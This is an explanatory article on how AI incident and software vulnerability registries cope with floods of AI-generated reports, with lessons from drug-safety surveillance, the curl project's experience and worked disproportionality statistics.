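# AI Incident Registries Under Report Floods: What Drug Safety Surveillance Can Teach

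## What are incident registries, and why look to drug safety?

An AI incident registry is an organised, lasting collection of reports about AI incidents, which are events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A vulnerability registry collects reports of flaws in software or AI systems that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Both exist so that people who build, buy or regulate these systems can learn from failures they did not witness. Both depend on staff to read the reports, and AI now lets people write a plausible report with almost no effort. A report flood occurs when a registry receives more reports than its staff can assess.

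Drug safety agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They hold millions of reports of suspected side effects, many incomplete or duplicated and some prompted by a newspaper story or a lawsuit, and they have developed methods for drawing conclusions from these reports despite their flaws. Several researchers and policy groups have proposed that AI registries borrow from this field, which is called pharmacovigilance.

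### The path of a report

Suppose a registry receives 1,000 reports a week and its staff can read 200. (The registry is fictitious and will return as a worked example; its statistics use ten weeks of intake, or 10,000 reports.) One of the 1,000 comes from a man who writes that a chatbot told his mother to stop taking her heart medicine. In a well-run registry his report passes through six stages:

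1. Intake: the report arrives through a web form or another program, and the registry stores it with a date and a number.
2. Duplicate check: staff or software look for the same incident among the reports already on file. The man's sister may have written too, and a local paper may have covered the story, which would make three reports of one incident.
3. Coding: someone translates the free text into fixed terms for the product, the harm and its severity, so that a computer can count this report along with others.
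4. Analysis: the registry looks for patterns, for example whether bad medical advice makes up an unusually large share of the reports about this chatbot.
5. Investigation: if a pattern looks odd, people go back to the original reports, ask for chat logs, question the developer and look for innocent explanations.
6. Action: a warning, a fix, a new rule, or a decision to leave things as they are.

People have traditionally done most of the work that follows intake. In the fictitious registry, 800 reports a week go unread, so the backlog reaches 8,000 after ten weeks. Real registries have the same stages in some form. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a public submission form, a queue where editors review submissions, a list of reports that may have issues, and a view of all classifications.

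### Registries of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database goes back to late 2018. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the project began because AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes, since nobody had built a shared record of them. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, systematically collect their failures. Anyone can submit a report to the database. Most reports are news articles, and human editors group the articles about one event under a single incident number. On 21 September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured incident 1697 and report 7977. These are serial numbers and may overstate the totals, but they suggest between four and five reports per incident.

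The database is growing. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the total for 2024. The editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three months before that, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*.

These figures don't show a trend in harm. At least 13 of the 148 summer entries name Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, in their titles because Atherton noticed manipulated media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. Other entries in the same batch concern events from 2020 and 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and the same caution probably applies to the annual growth figures, since more editorial effort produces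 more recorded incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates most of this work. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on a news-tracking service, groups articles about the same event, and attaches an AI-generated summary, labels and a justification to each. On 3 December 2026 it held about 19,565 entries, up from about 17,991 when the newest entry dated from 29 September. That is some 1,570 new entries in roughly two months, more than ten times what the human editors of the AI Incident Database added in three months. Many of these entries describe no harm. The monitor also collects hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and it lists as a hazard Elon Musk's warning, in interviews and podcasts, that AI might wipe out humanity.

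AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent collection, also relies on people to compile cases, largely from public sources, and it includes disputes as well as harms. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the reports in the AI Incident Database along five classification schemes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers at this task. The tracker collects no reports of its own, so better sorting can't recover incidents that the database's editors missed.

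Incident registries contain many news reports but little from the companies that run the systems, which McGregor blames on liability. If a company writes a careful account of how its product hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyer can demand that account in court, so the people who best understand a failure have the strongest reason not to record it. Many firms do keep what McGregor calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, but under names that avoid the word "harm". Governments could compel disclosure, as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do for the most serious cases, but a public list of harms increases the legal exposure of powerful firms and is politically hard to set up.

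### Registries of vulnerabilities

Security flaws have had a shared record for much longer. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed flaw one identifier, made up of a year and a serial number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is the flaw in the Log4j logging library that organisations worldwide rushed to fix in December 2021. The programme authorises several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products; others are national response teams, security firms and research groups.

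A bare CVE record may contain little more than a short description and some links. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is meant to add a severity score, the type of weakness, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. Of the six stages, the numbering authorities handle intake and the duplicate check, and the National Vulnerability Database handles much of the coding. Companies then use the results to decide what to fix first.

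A vulnerability report has a large advantage over an incident report because a competent reader can often test it, for example by checking whether the input crashes the program. The chatbot conversation about heart medicine is harder to test because it happened once, on one person's phone, and the model may have changed since. The two kinds of report also differ politically. McGregor observes that governments have long experience of coordinating security data and that most parties see this as serving both private and public interests. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and widen the scope later.

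### Spontaneous reporting of side effects

AI incident reports resemble reports of drug reactions, which regulators collect because clinical trials can't find every side effect. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, point to limits of size, duration, scope and ethics, and to trial populations that differ from the patients who later take the drug. Size alone can cause a trial to miss a rare side effect. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000 and a trial gives the drug to 3,000 people, the chance that nobody in the trial suffers it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer it.

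To catch such cases, regulators use spontaneous reporting, which means they accept reports from anyone who chooses to send one rather than following a fixed group of patients. They deliberately keep the threshold for reporting low. The European Medicines Agency asks patients to report a suspected side effect even if they are unsure that the medicine caused it, and even if the leaflet already lists it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026).

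Each case report follows an international format, with fields for the drugs (each marked as a suspect or as something the patient also took), the reactions, the time from first dose to reaction, the illness under treatment, the patient's age, sex and weight, the outcome, the country, and the type of reporter. Coders translate the reactions into MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that "dizzy" and "dizziness" count as the same reaction. Many fields stay empty. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found the patient's sex in only 53.8% of reports in the main US database and the patient's weight in 5.8% of reports in the global one.

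The same study counted the reports in four large databases as of 31 December 2025, and again after a matching program had removed duplicates:

| Database | Who runs it | All reports | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase (global) | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization | 42.4 million | 39.5 million |
| FAERS (US, mainly medicines) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 26.3 million | 20.3 million |
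| VAERS (US, vaccines) | FDA and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| JADER (Japan) | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency | 0.9 million | most of the 0.9 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some reports more than once. VigiBase collects from more than 160 countries and contains over half of the reports in each of FAERS and VAERS. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, also counts differently. It held over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Reports outnumber cases because one case can produce a first report and several follow-ups.

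The FDA has replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the regulatory affairs society RAPS says launched on 11 March 2026. AEMS replaces seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. VAERS data also appear in AEMS, although the FDA and CDC still manage VAERS jointly. Research on data from before the change uses the old name, FAERS.

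As with the Kosovo entries, the contents of these collections depend on who does the reporting. Consumers send 53.4% of the reports in FAERS and physicians 25.0%, while in Japan physicians send 70.5% and consumers 7.4%. Lawyers send 2.5% of FAERS reports, the highest share in any of the databases that Panajotovikj and Mestres could compare on this point. They advise readers to attribute all such differences to the reporting systems, not to medicine.

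### What a signal is

Drug agencies search this material for signals. A signal is a possible link between a product and a harm that is strong enough to justify an investigation. Under the definition EMA uses, a single observed reaction can count as a signal if it warrants a closer look. Tan and colleagues list the reasons why reports alone can't prove that a product caused a harm: many reactions go unreported, the databases contain no comparison group of people who took no drug, and they hold little information on how many people took each drug.

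In 2025, Europe's EudraVigilance database took in nearly 1.8 million reports on medicines already on the market, or about 4,900 a day. It receives as many reports in two days as the AI Incident Database has numbered since it began. Routine screening of EudraVigilance, together with sources such as the medical literature, gave EMA's signal team 1,201 potential signals to review in detail. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by member states. About 85% of the 60 drew on EudraVigilance data. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* is a comparable public list for the United States.

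The 1.8 million reports led to about 1,200 detailed reviews, and that ratio is the main attraction for registries with too few people to read their reports. But it depends on a good deal of human work done before any statistical analysis. Reports usually reach EudraVigilance through drug companies and national authorities, which have to send them in the standard format. An AI registry with an open web form has to do that work itself or analyze reports that haven't had it.

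### Who proposed the transfer

The idea of treating AI harms like side effects appeared first in medicine. In 2024, Balendran and colleagues drew lessons from pharmacovigilance for monitoring algorithms in health care, where drug safety already deals with the same regulators and patients (npj Digital Medicine).

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a US federal body, recommended adverse event reporting for AI in general. Some of the same people then worked on a study for California's governor, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue, much as drug regulators do about trials, that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so someone has to watch what happens after release. They expect a reporting system to reveal harms that nobody thought to list in advance. From health care they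 mostly took the institutional design, the idea that a government has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may send one, and who can see it. They favour a mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Work from 2026 has borrowed the measurement of exposure, meaning how much people use a system, from epidemiology.

Bommasani and colleagues cite aviation, road vehicles and cybersecurity as possible models alongside drug safety, and McGregor's model was aviation. But air crashes are rare, and investigators can spend a year or more on one. That approach suits a small number of grave AI incidents. It offers little help with 1,000 reports a week that contain little detail and partly repeat one another, which is the kind of material drug agencies have learned to handle. The analogy with drug safety is probably weakest in how incidents are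 coded. Medicine has one dictionary of reactions and fairly stable products, while the AI Incident Database must classify incidents as different as a camera mistaking the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and a companion chatbot allegedly influencing a teenager towards suicide.

Cost is another difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues count limited cost among the benefits of adverse event reporting, because companies and users bear a burden only when something has gone wrong, while the agency mostly waits for reports. They also concede that reading the reports is expensive. Administering and reviewing compulsory incident reports is estimated to cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Both points assume that each report comes from someone who experienced something and took the trouble to write it down. A program can file thousands of reports effortlessly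 without having experienced anything, and the agency still has to pay for someone to read them.

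## What happens when reports become cheap to produce?

The fictitious registry falls 800 reports further behind every week. If the staff read reports in order of arrival, the wait also grows. The registry has received 10,000 reports by the end of week 10. At 200 a week, the staff reach the last of them at the end of week 50, after it has waited 40 weeks. A report that arrives at the end of week *t* waits 4*t* weeks, so one that arrives at the end of the first year waits four years. If the flood stopped that day, the staff would need those four years to clear the backlog of 41,600 reports.

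Doubling the staff shortens the wait but doesn't stop it growing. With 400 reports read each week, the last report of week 10 waits 15 weeks and the last report of the year waits 78. The queue stops growing only when staff read reports as fast as they arrive. This is also why a flood can seem to start without warning. Staff who can read 200 reports a week keep up with 190, but if intake rises to 210, they fall behind by ten every week, even though hardly anyone would notice the twenty extra reports.

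The staff could read the newest reports first. Some people would then get a quick answer, but four reports in five would never get one. The staff also find fewer real cases, whichever order they choose. Suppose 200 reports a week used to arrive, 30 of them described something real, and the staff read them all. If 800 worthless reports a week are added, staff who pick 200 of the 1,000 at random will find about six of the 30 real cases, even though harm has not fallen.

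### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

Software security has figures for both costs. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000. Each finding would therefore cost about nine cents to produce and $36 to check, a ratio of roughly 400 to one. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast Security sells security products. But even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

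Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. It has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and game consoles, and a security team of seven. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupies three or four team members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote. Some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report can take all the time a volunteer has for the project that week.

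Reporters used to have to put in effort too. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg recalled that people once spent a lot of time finding something to report. That effort kept the number of reports down, though nobody had designed it as a filter, and a detailed report suggested that someone had done the work. In May 2025 the curl team received a report about HTTP/3, a web protocol, with a demonstration of the attack, a description of the test setup and debugger output. The function it blamed did not exist, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted wasting far too much time on it.

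AI has made some of the checking easier. Reports to curl now often include a working reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, which used to take considerable skill to build. Yet Stenberg finds that better reports take more time to handle, from hours to days per issue. The team can close a false report once someone notices that the function it describes doesn't exist, but when a bug is real, they must decide whether it endangers anyone and, if it does, work out when it entered the code, write a fix and publish a warning.

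### Seven years of reports to curl

The curl project aims to publish every security report after handling it, including the wrong ones, so its history is unusually easy to follow. From April 2019 it ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. Reports came through HackerOne, a commercial bug bounty platform.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
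| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 through HackerOne | none |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day | 15–16% (April) |
| Several days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | no figure |
| 5 November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

Most reports were useless even before AI. Around April 2025, Stenberg counted 520 reports received over six years. Of these, 78 described vulnerabilities and 104 described bugs unrelated to security. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term at the time for junk written by a language model. The other 327, well over half of the total, were wrong or irrelevant for other reasons.

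The fall to 5% in 2025 is hard to interpret. At two reports a week, the half-year contained about 50, so 5% means two or three confirmed flaws, compared with seven or eight at the old rate. Stenberg classed about 20% of the submissions as AI slop, but adding that much to the earlier mix would have lowered the confirmed share only from 15% to 12%. The rest of the drop came from poor reports that he couldn't immediately identify as AI-generated, though he often suspected they were, and perhaps from chance. The decline continued, though. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg's account of the process that September, reports an intake of three or four submissions a week, and *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025, his regular email, records the week with twelve submissions and no confirmed flaw. By the time of the talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg put the genuine share at one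 in 20 or 30, down from one in six.

The project tried several defences. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 the project ended the bounty.

Then the reports improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes twice the report volume of 2025, with the share confirmed as vulnerabilities back at its old level. Many more of the other reports identified real bugs, and almost every reporter was now using AI. Later that spring, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that he was spending nearly all his working days on security reports. *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 reports that 18 arrived within 24 hours on 14 May, as many as the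 project had received in two months two years earlier.

The team closed its intake for all of July to recover. Stenberg expected a pile of saved-up reports when it reopened on 3 August, but *Daniel's week* of 23 August 2026 mentions only a trickle. In September the team cleared its inbox, and the next wave arrived within days (*Daniel's week*, 13 September 2026). In mid-October the team had days with about ten reports each (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). A registry that plans its staffing around average intake will probably fail in weeks like these.

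Since late October the project has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg's announcement of the change, concedes that each report still takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws, which he saw no way to avoid.

By mid-November Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl during 2026, the same number the bounty had found between 2019 and July 2025. In *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, he expected to publish 19 vulnerabilities with the next release, and the team had just postponed a new batch of 25 minor findings until after it. He also finds the reports harder to count now that most arrive outside HackerOne, so the series in the table may not continue.

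### Did ending the bounty help?

Ending payments may not explain the drop in junk reports, because the project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time. On 4 February Stenberg thought the early data showed little difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he reported that the flow of reports had largely stopped, and wondered whether some senders hadn't found the new address. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying anyone, and reports came back in greater numbers than ever.

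So the lack of a reward did not keep the volume down, and it doesn't obviously explain the better quality either. When someone asked what the project had changed, bagder replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, although such a poll mostly attracts those who recognise the problem. One member of the audience at his talk worked on a project that had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in bad reports.

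Paying for reports may still attract false ones. Google kept paying for reports of flaws in its open-source software, and on 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Three weeks later, Stenberg wrote that false reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring. People had the same AI tools in both cases, but only Google was paying for reports.

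This comparison is weak evidence because the two programmes cover different software under different rules. Google's "not valid" may also include accurate reports of bugs that pose no security risk, and curl receives many of those. Better tools probably account for most of the improvement at curl, while the end of the bounty may have discouraged some people from sending junk. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it is directing researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code, which requires more work from the sender.

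### Invented flaws and a blocked report

False reports do more damage once a registry has accepted them. In late July 2026 someone published a batch of advisories in a new GitHub repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. They received CVE numbers, and the National Vulnerability Database rated several of the flaws critical. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog compared six of the advisories with the source code, compiled the official releases and ran the sample attacks exactly as published, but nothing crashed. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Another listed a fix in a version where the file concerned had not changed. In a wider audit of 55 advisories from the same GitHub account, JFrog judged 54 to be complete fabrications, while the other contained a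 real bug.

The fabrications got through because no step required anyone to reproduce the reported flaws. According to Berger, practically anyone can submit a description and propose a severity score through the public form run by MITRE, which operates the CVE programme. Berger also reports that the National Vulnerability Database had already cut back its own analysis because of a backlog. Removing the entries took more effort, and a post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but demands plenty of it before taking one down. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. By then the entries had been public for days, and companies often let software open repair jobs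 automatically for anything rated critical. Berger adds that an AI agent assigned such a job might try to repair code that doesn't exist.

Outsiders could not have done this to curl so easily, because the project is its own numbering authority and Stenberg and his colleagues learn of any CVE that someone tries to file against it.

A crude limit on reports can block important ones. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, relays a *Financial Times* story that Apple had received so many convincing but worthless reports that it limited how many each researcher can keep open at a time. Bynario, an Italian start-up, had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. One could reportedly give an attacker full control of a Mac and might sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple's system blocked Bynario's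 report of that flaw because the company had reached its limit.

The obstacle was the limit itself, although the headline suggests that the flaw was buried among junk reports. Such a limit protects staff from a prolific sender without anyone having to judge the reports, but because no one judges them, an important report gets no exception. Bynario was also part of the flood, with dozens of findings of its own. A sender who knows about the limit can send the worst findings first and hold back the minor ones, but only if the sender can tell which are worst, and Stenberg finds AI tools still weak at this.

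### Three floods and their remedies

Registries can face a flood of false reports, true but trivial reports, or true reports about the same thing. Each kind of flood needs a different remedy, as the example of the fictitious registry with 1,000 reports a week shows.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 reports are false, like the SQLite advisories. The registry then needs a quick test to identify them. For software, a program can check in seconds whether a file has as many lines as an advisory implies. If the test catches all 800, the staff are back to 200 reports and can keep up. Reading the most alarming reports first would make matters worse, because a critical flaw is as easy to invent as a small one. People reporting flaws to curl always called them critical, which Stenberg blamed on the bounty's top prize of $10,000.

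If all 1,000 reports are true but 950 are trivial, checking whether they are true removes none of them. This has roughly been curl's position since the spring of 2026. For example, the project signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service with which Anthropic searches important open-source software for flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg's report on the first results, begins with an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were bugs that put nobody at risk, three were not bugs at all, and one was wrong and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Harmless bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year, though the team had meanwhile raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Many of the problems were ones that no user had ever run into.

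A registry flooded like this has to rank its reports or persuade senders to rank them. According to *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026, Aisle, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, sent curl 160 findings that month, labelled as ordinary bugs, and the team has been fixing them in whatever order it likes, without a deadline. The Anthropic batch was also mostly accurate, but the team had to assess all 45 findings promptly because they were labelled as vulnerabilities.

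Ignoring someone who sends trivial reports is risky, however. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using OSS-Scanner had reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team rated the flaw high severity, its first such rating since October 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The project also cannot refuse to assign CVE numbers to all minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE programme has an appeals process through which someone else would assign them.

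Finally, suppose that the 1,000 reports are all true and important but describe only 200 incidents, each reported five times. Grouping them leaves 200 cases a week, which the staff can handle. Duplicates have become more common at curl because several people run the same tools on the same code. They are also more detailed than human duplicates were. Discarding duplicates would lose information, since five people who independently suffered the same harm are better evidence than one. A registry that counts reports needs to distinguish these from reports by five people who ran the same scanner, which are no better evidence than a single report.

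Real floods of reports contain both true and false ones, and the proportions can change quickly. The main problem for curl shifted from false reports in December 2025 to true ones by April 2026. A detector for fabricated reports built over that winter would have been little use by spring.

### What is known about AI incident registries

The evidence for AI incident registries is much thinner. The AI Incident Database's quarterly additions rose from 109 to 148 during 2026, but those figures count only what the editors accepted. They don't show how many submissions the editors received or rejected, or whether an automated reporter wrote any of them. The OECD's monitor grew faster, but its automation is on the receiving side, so that growth isn't evidence of machine-written submissions either. The expectation that machine-written submissions will overwhelm incident registries therefore rests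 on what has happened in software security.

This experience may not carry over to incident registries. They pay no bounties, and nobody builds a career on being credited with an incident number. The AI Incident Database mostly takes news articles, so a fabricator would first have to get a false story published. However, the project with the 600% increase had no bounty either, and a company's competitors, or people suing it, have their own motives for filing reports. Registries could also receive reports from a counterpart to scanning, in which a program puts thousands of questions to a chatbot and reports every dangerous answer as an incident. Each report would be accurate, but nobody would have been harmed.

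The largest difference is that an incident report is much harder to test than a vulnerability report. A program could make up the whole report about the mother's heart medicine, including the mother and the son who wrote it, and could even add a log of the chat. False reports may therefore trouble incident registries for longer than they troubled curl. Better AI tools probably made curl's reports more accurate because a tool can run the code and check its claim before anyone sends it. A program that makes up a conversation has nothing to check it against, so a better model would only make the story more convincing.

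## How is a signal found without knowing how many people were exposed?

A registry that can't read all its reports can still count them, as long as staff or software have coded each one by system and harm. But raw counts are misleading because popular products collect more reports. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a study of a veterinary drug, gives an example from human medicine. In 2024, paracetamol attracted 727 reports of side effects, while meloxicam, another painkiller, attracted 10. Far more people take paracetamol, so the difference doesn't mean it is about 70 times as dangerous.

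Registries seldom have a count of a system's users, so they usually can't calculate reports per user. Disproportionality analysis doesn't need that count because it compares reports with other reports. Suppose a coding agent has U users, a fraction r of them lose data to it, and a fraction q of those people report the loss. The registry receives U × r × q reports of lost data. Reports of the agent's other problems also grow in proportion to U, so lost data as a share of all the agent's reports doesn't depend on U. An analyst can compare that share with the same share for other systems. The fraction q also cancels out, but only if users of every system are equally selective about which harms they report, and often they aren't.

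### The two-by-two table

In ten weeks the fictitious registry has received 10,000 reports. Of these, 500 concern system A, 200 name the harm "agent deleted user data", and 40 do both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each report names one system and one harm. Subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Agent deleted user data | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | a = 40 | b = 460 | 500 |
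| All other systems | c = 160 | d = 9,340 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Deletions make up 8% of the reports about system A and 1.68% of the reports about all other systems. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the 8% divided by the 1.68%:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.08 ÷ 0.01684 = 4.75

To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the PRR by exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d))). That factor is 1.40 here, so the interval runs from 3.4 to 6.6.

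The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds that a report about system A names a deletion are 40 to 460, and for other systems they are 160 to 9,340:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = 373,600 ÷ 73,600 = 5.08

The two measures nearly agree when the harm is rare among the reports, as it is here. The ROR has a small practical advantage because swapping the table's rows and columns doesn't change it, so nobody can compute it the wrong way round. Tan and colleagues define the PRR with the rows and columns swapped. Their version divides system A's share of the deletion reports (20%) by its share of all other reports (4.7%), which gives 4.26 instead of 4.75, while the ROR stays at 5.08.

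Another approach is to work out how many reports to expect if system A had no particular connection with deletions. System A attracts 5% of all reports, so it should attract about 5% of the 200 deletion reports:

Expected count = 500 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 10

The registry has 40, four times as many. (The ratio is lower than the PRR because system A's own 40 reports are part of the 200.) Bate and colleagues built the information component (IC) on this comparison in 1998. As Huang and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*, explain, it is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the pair divided by the probability it would have if system and harm were independent. An IC of 0 means that the count is as expected, and each further unit means a doubling. The original version took its estimates from a set of beta distributions.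 Analysts now often use a simpler form, which adds one half to both counts:

IC = log₂[(40 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 0.5)] = 1.95

*Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs in FAERS, gives a convenient formula for the lower end of the 95% interval, in which O is the observed count:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−1.5)

For system A this comes to 1.95 − 0.52 − 0.01 = 1.42, so even the cautious estimate is 2 to the power of 1.42, or about 2.7, times the expected count.

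### When is a ratio high enough?

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which used reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, gives the best-known thresholds of at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared grows as the counts in the table move further from those expected if there were no link. A value of 4 is slightly above the cutoff for significance at the conventional 5% level. System A's value is 93, so the pair passes easily.

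Such limits are conventions. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual ones and note that analysts vary the minimum number of reports with the database and the drug:

| Measure | System A | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.75 (3.4 to 6.6) | at least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
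| ROR | 5.08 (3.5 to 7.3) | lower bound above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.95 (lower bound 1.42) | lower bound above 0 |

When a pair passes the statistical test, specialists call it a "signal of disproportionate reporting", although it is not yet a signal. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that the statistic only measures how often people report two things together, and that someone must read the reports and check whether the link is new and plausible before calling it a signal. "Flag" is a less confusing word for the statistical result. In an early draft guideline, EMA chose the PRR to produce flags in EudraVigilance, but it now uses the ROR.

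### Why small counts need shrinkage

Suppose a little-used system B has five reports in the ten weeks, and one of them names a deletion. The expected count is 5 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1, so the observed count is ten times the expected one. That ratio is much higher than system A's, but it rests on a single report. Even if system B has no special tendency to delete anything, the chance of at least one such report is nearly 10%. A registry with hundreds of little-used systems will see many cases like this.

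Shrinkage means moving such estimates towards "no link", and moving them further when there is less evidence. The IC does this by adding a half to both the observed and expected counts. System A's ratio falls only from 4 to 3.86, but system B's falls from 10 to 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5. System B's IC is 1.32 with a lower bound of −2.46, far below zero, so the data are compatible with a fifth of the expected rate. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) proposed this kind of shrinkage for any ratio of observed to expected counts, partly because users can easily see what it does.

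The IC formula also makes a separate minimum count unnecessary, because the lower bound can rise above zero only with three or more reports, however small the expected count is.

### Learning the amount of shrinkage from the data

Adding one half is a fixed choice, and a registry might do better by estimating from its own reports how often large ratios occur. The empirical Bayes method does this. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) recommended it after comparing several ways to rank the cells of a table with millions of cells, most of which held a count of 0 or 1.

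The method assumes that each pair of system and harm has a true ratio λ, which is 1 if there is no link. The observed count N then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ × E, where E is the expected count. Before looking at a particular pair, the analyst assumes that its λ comes from a mixture of two gamma distributions (flexible curves over the positive numbers):

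g(λ) = w × Gamma(λ; α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × Gamma(λ; α₂, β₂)

One curve usually describes the many pairs with a ratio close to 1, and the other describes the few with higher ratios. A computer finds the values of w, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂ that make the counts in the whole table most probable. Bayes' theorem then gives an updated distribution of λ for each pair. Each curve's updated mean is (α + N) ÷ (β + E), and the weight shifts towards the curve that makes the pair's count more probable.

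Suppose the weights from the registry's table are 90% on a curve with mean 1 (α = β = 10), which represents "no link", and 10% on a curve with mean 4 (α = 2, β = 0.5). For system A, a count of 40 is almost impossible under the first curve, so nearly all the weight moves to the second, and the estimate stays at 4.0. For system B, one report is only weak evidence, so about 78% of the weight stays on the first curve, and the estimate drops from 10 to about 2.0.

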